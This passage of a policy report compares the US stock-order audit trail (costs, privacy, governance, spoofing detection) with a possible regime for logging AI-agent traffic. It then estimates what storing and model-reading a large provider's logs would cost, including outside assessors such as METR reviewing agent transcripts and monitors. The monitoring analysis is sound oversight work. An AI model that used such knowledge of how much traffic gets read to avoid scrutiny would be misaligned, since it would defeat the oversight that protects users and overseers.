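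Fifty milliseconds is a long time for a trading program. If the broker's clock ran 50 milliseconds fast and the exchange's ran 50 milliseconds slow, an order that took 1 millisecond to arrive would appear to have reached the exchange 99 milliseconds before the broker sent it. The identifiers would still show the true sequence. Accurate clocks matter more when regulators compare orders that share no identifier, for example to find out which of two traders acted first.

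Regulators can use the database to investigate a crash, but the data arrives far too late to help them stop one. Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the order, and they learn of basic errors by noon. Regulators can see the raw data the next morning. Firms have until the third day to send corrections, for example if the exchange mistyped R52 and broke the chain, and the fully linked record is due on the sixth.

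The broker and the exchange each report the order when it passes between them, so each report can be checked against the other. Citadel Securities and an association of trading firms want the SEC to drop some of this double reporting because the exchange's record already contains the order. The SEC has asked whether a single report would be less accurate. Dropping the broker's report may be reasonable where the exchange is a supervised company with no stake in the order. Dropping one of the two reports would be a bad idea for agents, because an airline and a travel company in a dispute over a fare would each have a reason to change the record.

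### Ten times the expected volume

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, its designers expected the system to handle about 58 billion records a day. The 154 trillion events in 2024 averaged about 611 billion per trading day. Options quotes, which are offers to buy or sell options at a stated price, grew especially fast. SEC staff calculated that the median daily number rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

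| Estimate or budget | Yearly central cost |
|---|---|
| SEC's estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| First budget for 2025 | $248 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in May | $228 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in November | $188 million |
| First budget for 2026 | $156 million |
| 2026 budget, revised in March | $147 million |

The SEC's estimate of the volume was badly wrong, but each record costs less than it expected. The 2016 figures imply $3.82 per million records. If 2026 has as many events as 2024, the current budget works out to about 95 cents per million. Lawmakers who estimate the cost of recording agents from today's traffic could also misjudge the volume, because nobody can reliably predict how many messages agents will exchange in eight years.

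More than half of the current budget, $77.5 million, pays for rented storage and computing, according to CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026). Another $50.3 million goes to fixed operating fees and $8.9 million to lawyers. The operating fees include $21.3 million for the part of the system that handles customer information, even though brokers no longer have to report customers' names to it.

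These are only the central costs. Every broker and exchange also pays for software to produce its reports and for staff to correct them. The total is unknown, and in April 2026 the SEC was still asking firms what they spent on reporting. The full cost of a law on agent traffic would probably be unknown too. The budget of a central archive would be public, but it would not include what thousands of companies spent to connect to it.

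Most of the savings since 2024 come from storing and processing less. Under changes approved in March 2026, the exchanges can delete all data after three years, certain options quotes after six months and intermediate copies after 15 days. They no longer have to link records before the final version unless a regulator asks, and their spending now has a ceiling. A critic quoted in FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System* predicted that investor protection would be the "ultimate casualty". That could be true for frauds that take more than three years to surface. But the cuts show how much a recording system can save by setting a different retention period for each kind of record.

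### Numbers in place of names

The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses, birth dates, account numbers and social security numbers in the system. The SEC dropped this plan in stages. In March 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In January 2025 FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, argued publicly that the system should stop collecting personal information about ordinary investors. The next month, the SEC exempted Americans' names, addresses and birth years from reporting. An order in January 2026 made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete what they had already collected.

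Regulators can still follow one person's trades across several brokers. Each broker converts the customer's social security number into a code and sends only the code to an isolated part of the CAT, which converts it again into a customer number. The same social security number always produces the same customer number, so a customer with accounts at three brokers has one number. However, anyone who could run both conversions could identify the customers by trying every nine-digit number, as with fingerprints of short messages. The method is also less reliable for foreigners, who may have given different identity documents to different brokers.

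To learn who is behind a customer number, a regulator has to ask the broker, usually through an older request system, and the broker has ten business days to reply. This arrangement keeps names out of the main database, but the replies create their own risk. One commenter told the SEC that a single reply could contain tens or even hundreds of thousands of social security numbers in plain text.

The American Securities Association, which led the industry's opposition to the data collection, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Randall also reports that a lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data had strengthened calls to remove investors' identifiers. The association argued that the earlier collection of personal data violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against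 unreasonable searches. Investors have challenged the CAT more broadly in a Texas court, which in February 2026 put the case on hold until July.

Removing names addresses only part of the objection, because the database still tracks people who aren't suspected of anything. The SEC has asked what would stop a dishonest official from using the CAT to monitor someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". The system already logs its users and restricts their access. Unlike the ChatGPT conversations, the central data is also unavailable to private litigants, and the rules forbid its commercial use.

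### Who pays and who decides

Brokers pay much of the cost but have no vote on how the exchanges run the system. Each exchange has one vote, as does FINRA, and many exchanges belong to the same few companies. FINRA complained in October 2025 that four groups controlled 21 of the 27 votes. A committee that includes brokers can only give advice. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the brokers' association SIFMA, blames this arrangement for insular decisions and large cost overruns.

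Under a 2023 funding model, brokers and exchanges shared the database's cost, but exchanges could pass their share on to brokers. Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association sued. On July 25, 2025, a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down the model, mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass on their costs, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The court did not rule the database itself illegal. It put its decision on hold so that the SEC could do an economic analysis, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported.

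In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement, under which the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the cost of a trade. Exchanges can't directly pass on their third, and they can't bill brokers under the model after March 2028. The American Securities Association went back to court within days.

FINRA (2026) set the brokers' fee at $0.000001 per share from May 2026. In the example, the broker would pay $0.0006 for the 600 shares that traded. The fee is so low partly because CAT LLC expects to collect only $15.1 million in fees this year and to take the other $131.9 million from a reserve it built up earlier. MIAX (2026), an exchange operator, described a separate fee for brokers, due to start in June, to recover the last $39 million of an older $212 million bill.

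Because the fee is based on shares traded, the broker pays nothing for the 400 cancelled shares, even though they also produced records. A trader whose program sends thousands of orders and cancels nearly all of them can add thousands of records to the database and pay almost nothing. If a law made companies pay for recording agents, charging per message or per megabyte would give them a reason to limit needless traffic, but it could also tempt them to report less.

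On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data to the SEC or a contractor it chose, and Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's budget. Randall says the plan would cut costs by more than $100 million a year, but the audit trail's budget had already fallen by that much between the first 2025 version and the current one. SIFMA supports the proposal, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), and the American Securities Association has welcomed it. The public can comment until January 25, 2027.

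If the SEC paid the costs from its own budget, the main user of the data would have to justify them to Congress. However, this would also put the whole archive under a government agency, which is what people worried about surveillance have most reason to fear. The same choice would arise with an archive of agent traffic, which would contain more personal information.

### What regulators use it for

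The CAT is the only source that shows regulators individual orders across all markets. The older request system covers only completed trades, so it would show the purchase of 600 shares but not the original order for 1,000 or the cancellation.

Cancelled orders are important evidence of spoofing, in which a trader places orders without meaning to complete them. For example, a trader who wants to sell shares at a higher price might place large buy orders through one broker so that demand looks strong, sell through another broker as the price rises, and then cancel the buy orders. A record of completed trades would show only an ordinary sale. The CAT also includes the cancelled orders, and regulators can use the customer number to connect them with the sale.

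In its response to the SEC's review, FINRA called the system critical for overseeing its more than 3,200 member firms. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC in 2025 that it needed the customer numbers to carry out its duties. Both accounts are credible because these organisations use the data, and the explanation of spoofing shows why older records were not enough. But the accounts don't show how many cases would have failed without the CAT, or whether a smaller system could have supported most of them. In April, the SEC asked the public whether the CAT was necessary and which features it could do without.

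A complete record of orders also leaves out the trader's reasons. Cancelling 400 shares is normal, and the records in the example would look the same whether the investor changed their mind or had planned to cancel from the start. Regulators have to infer intent from a repeated pattern or find it in messages, which brokers keep under a separate rule. An agent's chain of thought might show the reason, but a system modelled on the CAT would not collect it.

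### Which features could work for agents

Stock orders are unusually easy to record because each one has a security, a price, a quantity and a direction, and a program can check each field. Even so, firms send their reports in several formats, and the SEC says that converting them takes computing power and can make the data harder to interpret. Messages between AI agents are less uniform than stock orders, since an agent can word the same request for a fare in many different ways.

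The CAT records little free-form communication. On some exchange floors, people still announce orders and prices aloud. Exchanges asked the SEC to exempt these announcements from reporting permanently, and in June 2025 it exempted them until July 2030. The exempt spoken orders also enter the system electronically, so regulators lose little information. But when an AI agent gives its helper a task in ordinary language, there may be no second version with fixed fields.

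Stock trading is also limited to certain places and participants. The SEC's proposal covers 29 exchanges and associations, and a broker needs a licence to trade. An AI agent can contact almost any server, and the people responsible for it may be unknown. CAT-like rules would not have required reports of the notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other, because a note isn't an order, route, trade or cancellation.

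Payments and bookings are the best candidates for a similar system. The payment request in the Lisbon example has an amount, a payer, a payee and a time, much like a stock order, and payment companies already have to identify their customers. Regulators could require both sides to report these fields with linked identifiers and synchronised clocks. Comparing the two reports would reveal a payment that one side had left out or changed. An auditor would still need the text of the messages to see that the travel agent had misunderstood the traveller.

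The text of agents' messages should stay with the companies that exchanged them. The CAT handles names in a similar way. Its central database holds a number for each person, and the broker reveals who the person is only on request. A central record of agent traffic could hold times, identifiers and fingerprints of the messages, and an auditor with a specific reason could ask one of the companies for the message itself. A thief who broke into the central record would learn which companies' agents had dealt with each other, which can still be sensitive, but could not simply read their messages.

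The CAT's deadlines for corrections would be useful too. The system is designed to handle errors. It notifies firms of them and gives them a fixed time to respond, so most broken links are found within days.

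## What it would cost to store and read one large provider's traffic

Storing a year of the text that customers' software exchanges with Google's AI models would cost about $265,000 a month. Having a cheap AI model read all the new text would cost about $138 million a month, roughly 500 times as much. These are estimates, since no AI provider appears to have published what its logs cost. We calculated them with three formulas, which anyone with better figures can reuse.

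### The formulas

Providers measure traffic in tokens, or word fragments. An English token takes up about four bytes.

- Stored bytes per month = tokens × bytes per token × overhead ÷ compression
- Monthly storage bill = stored bytes per month × months kept × price
- Reading bill = share read × tokens × model price

Overhead is what the log adds to the text, such as times, identifiers and signatures. An overhead of 2 means these additions double the size. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured close to that difference between a sealed entry and an ordinary text log. A compression of 4 means software shrinks the result to a quarter of its size. The software has to compress the log before encrypting it, because encrypted data barely shrinks.

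Suppose a provider handles one quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens a month. The text takes up 4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Overhead doubles that to 8, and compression reduces it to 2. After a year the archive holds 24 petabytes. Storing it costs $24,000 a month at $0.001 per gigabyte, or $552,000 at $0.023. At $0.10 per million tokens, using a model to read a month's traffic once would cost $100 million, and reading 1% of it would cost $1 million.

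The storage formula gives the cost of a full archive. In the first month, the provider stores only 2 petabytes and pays a twelfth as much.

### Google's traffic at current prices

Google's models handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API in October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier (Rijo 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). At that rate, they would handle about 1.38 quadrillion tokens in 30 days.

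The storage company Wasabi charged at least $7.99 per terabyte a month (about $0.008 per gigabyte) in mid-November, according to *Wasabi Cloud Storage Pricing per TB, No Egress Fees*. *Cellar* (Guillemet, 2026) announced a price of €10 per terabyte at the hosting company Clever Cloud, starting December 1.

With the same overhead and compression as before, Google's API traffic would fill 2.8 petabytes a month, or 33 petabytes a year. Storing the full archive at Wasabi's price would cost $265,000 a month. Reading 1% of each month's traffic at $0.10 per million tokens would cost $1.4 million a month. The $0.10 price is an assumption, and a stronger model could easily cost ten times as much.

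Storage and reading costs both grow in proportion to traffic, so at these prices their ratio is the same for a company of any size. Reading costs more than storage once an auditor reads more than about 0.2% of the text.

The share of this traffic that passes between agents is unknown. Google's total also includes traffic from chatbots that answer people and programs that summarise documents. If a tenth of the total passed between agents, both bills would be a tenth as large. The total could also count some messages twice, because a message between two agents that both use Google's models is output for one and input for the other. The total leaves out messages that a harness sends without using a model, and traffic from agents that run on other companies' models.

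Any estimate will also go out of date quickly. Google's *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025* (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute, so traffic grew about 4.6 times in a year. Another year of growth at that rate would raise the storage bill to about $1.2 million a month and the cost of reading everything to $630 million.

### Low and high cases

The low case assumes that 90% of the tokens repeat earlier text, which the recorder doesn't save again, and that the provider deletes everything after three months. The high case uses the total for all of Google's AI services, which is 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month according to *Google's latest AI numbers are huge*, an undated news summary. It also assumes poorer compression, a search index, and fast disks. For one type of disk, Amazon's cloud charges $0.08 per gigabyte a month for the first 500 gigabytes and $0.06 after that, according to Control Cloud's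 *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a month | 138 trillion | 1.38 quadrillion | 3.2 quadrillion |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Overhead | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Compression | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Months kept | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Storage price per gigabyte a month | $0.008 | $0.008 | $0.06 |
| Size of the full archive | 0.8 petabytes | 33 petabytes | 307 petabytes |
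| **Storage bill a month** | **$6,600** | **$265,000** | **$18.4 million** |
| Model price per million tokens | $0.10 | $0.10 | $1 |
| **Reading 1% each month** | **$138,000** | **$1.4 million** | **$32 million** |
| **Reading everything each month** | **$13.8 million** | **$138 million** | **$3.2 billion** |

The high storage bill is about 2,800 times the low one. Most of that difference comes from choices a law or company could make, such as how long to keep the text and how quickly someone must be able to search it. Only a small part comes from the amount of traffic. In all three cases, reading 1% of the traffic costs more than storing all of it.

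### Repeated text and pictures

The harness usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step, so a recorder can receive the same text many times. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 2.55 million. A recorder that saves every request in full would store about 25 times as much text as one that saves only what is new.

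For a task of n equal steps, the ratio of total tokens to new tokens is (n + 1) ÷ 2. The low case assumes that a tenth of the tokens are new, which corresponds to a task of 19 steps. Google's totals probably include the repeated text, but the amount depends on how long its customers' agents run.

If the recorder saves only the new text, it also needs a way to detect when a harness has shortened or changed the earlier part of a conversation before sending it again. It could keep a fingerprint of each complete request, so that an auditor could rebuild the request from its parts and check that the fingerprints match. Saving only the new text also makes reading cheaper, because the auditor's model can read the finished conversation once instead of all 50 versions.

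Pictures, by contrast, raise the cost, because a picture's token count is a poor guide to its file size. Suppose a model counts a photo as 1,000 tokens. The formula would allow 4,000 bytes for it before overhead and compression, but the file might be 2 million bytes and hardly compress. If only 1% of Google's API tokens came from such photos, all different, the photos would take up 28 petabytes a month, ten times as much as all the text. The storage bill would rise from $265,000 to about $2.9 million a month.

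A recorder could save each picture once and refer to it afterwards. It could instead keep only a fingerprint of the picture, but then an auditor couldn't find out what an agent saw in a scanned contract. A law that requires recording "all content" would therefore need a separate rule for files.

### Searching, copying and protecting the archive

The cheapest storage suits records that nobody needs quickly. An investigator who wants every message about one booking needs an index and faster disks. At $0.06 per gigabyte, storing the middle case's full archive on fast disks would cost about $2 million a month. Keeping only the latest month on fast disks and the other eleven months in cheap storage would cost about $410,000. An index would add to either figure.

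The price per gigabyte also leaves out many charges. *Rising fees could undermine cloud budgets* (2026), a press release from the security distributor Loophold, cites a Wasabi survey in which fees, such as those for requests, retrieval and deletion, made up 50% of cloud storage bills and capacity made up 49%. Wasabi has an interest in this result, because it advertises that it charges no fees for requests or for moving data out. If the survey is roughly right, though, a customer of another storage company might have to double the estimate.

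In the same survey, only 19% of the data in one common kind of cloud storage was "cold", meaning companies opened it once a year or less. A company that puts its logs in a cheap archive, expecting never to open them, may end up paying the archive's high retrieval fees.

Sending a copy to an outside auditor can cost almost as much as keeping the archive. *Cloud Egress, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives starting prices of $0.09 per gigabyte for data leaving a cloud in Virginia and $0.12 in Singapore. At the Virginia price, sending one month of Google's API text would cost about $250,000. Large customers probably pay less, and at Clever Cloud's price of €10 per terabyte it would cost about €28,000. An auditor who works on the provider's own systems, as METR's team did at OpenAI, avoids the charge and doesn't create another copy that could be stolen.

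A backup and a complete copy held by a second writer would triple the middle case's storage bill to about $800,000 a month. Security is harder to price, and the formulas don't include it. The provider would need to manage encryption keys, record who opens the archive and test its defences.

Storage may also become more expensive. Klaba (2026) writes in *Public Cloud* that the cloud company OVHcloud was paying six times as much for memory as a year earlier because of demand from AI, and that storage costs were rising in a similar way. The company planned to charge customers 1.4% to 21.9% more for unchanged configurations. Even if storage prices rose sixfold, the middle case would cost $1.6 million a month, about as much as reading 1.2% of the traffic.

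Published budgets for large archives suggest that storage is only part of the expense. The 2026 budget for the US stock-order database includes $77.5 million for storage and computing, compared with about $3.2 million a year for storage in the middle case. The two systems hold different data, but much of the difference probably comes from linking and processing the records. Better figures for agents may follow. Amazon has announced that one of its cloud services will show customers the estimated cost of each agent, according to Control Cloud, though companies would still have to separate the cost of logging from the rest.

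### How much an outside assessor could read

OpenAI let METR's team use up to 400 million tokens a minute to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That is as much text as 1.2 million people could read at 250 words a minute, but only 1.25% of the traffic on Google's API. An assessor who used the whole allowance day and night would read 17 trillion tokens a month, which would cost $1.7 million at the assumed price.

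Reading transcripts closely costs far more than the assumed $0.10 per million tokens. METR's $400,000 investigation cost around $300 per transcript. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, that was about $100 per million, or 1,000 times the assumed price. The cost was high partly because the AI analysts went over the same material many times. At that rate, reading 1% of Google's API traffic would cost $1.4 billion a month. A provider could afford such a close reading after a serious incident, but not routinely.

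People would also have to check the conversations that the models flag. If a model read 1% of the traffic in conversations of 10,000 tokens and flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1.4 million alerts a month. Checking each for ten minutes would take about 1,400 full-time workers. At $50 an hour, their work would cost $11.5 million a month, eight times the cost of the model's reading. A provider could spend less by having the model read fewer conversations or by accepting that it will miss more. Paying for a better model may also save money if it raises fewer false alarms.

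Some outside access already exists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents, and has published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

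Outside assessors often depend on AI companies for their reading capacity. According to its website, METR has received access and tokens for its work from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An assessor who can read only as much as the company's free allowance permits depends on it operationally to some degree, even if both sides are honest. A law could reduce this dependence by setting a minimum allowance, or by having a regulator buy the computing power and charge the company for it.

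### What a small company would pay

Storing a single customer's text would cost little. Nearly 150 Google Cloud customers each processed about a trillion tokens in the year before October 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Google’s CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*. Under the middle case's assumptions, a year of text from one of these customers would take up 2 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive and would cost $16 a month to store at Wasabi's price. A cheap model could read the whole year's text for $100,000, or 1% of it for $1,000.

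A small travel company might use a billion tokens a year. Its log would fill 2 gigabytes, and a model could read all of it for $100. Even a full terabyte of storage would cost the company less than $100 a year.

Staff time doesn't shrink in the same way. Someone still has to connect the harness to the archive, decide what to delete, answer customers' requests for their data and check that the log works after each software update. The SEC estimates that brokers spend an average of 254 hours a year complying with their own recording rule. At an assumed $100 an hour, the same number of hours would cost the travel company about $25,000, more than 100 times what it would pay to store and read its log.

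Harness developers could do much of this work by building a standard log into their products, which a small company would then only have to switch on. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies, but the number of employees or tokens is a poor guide to risk, since a payment request takes only a few dozen tokens whether it is for $600 or $6 million.
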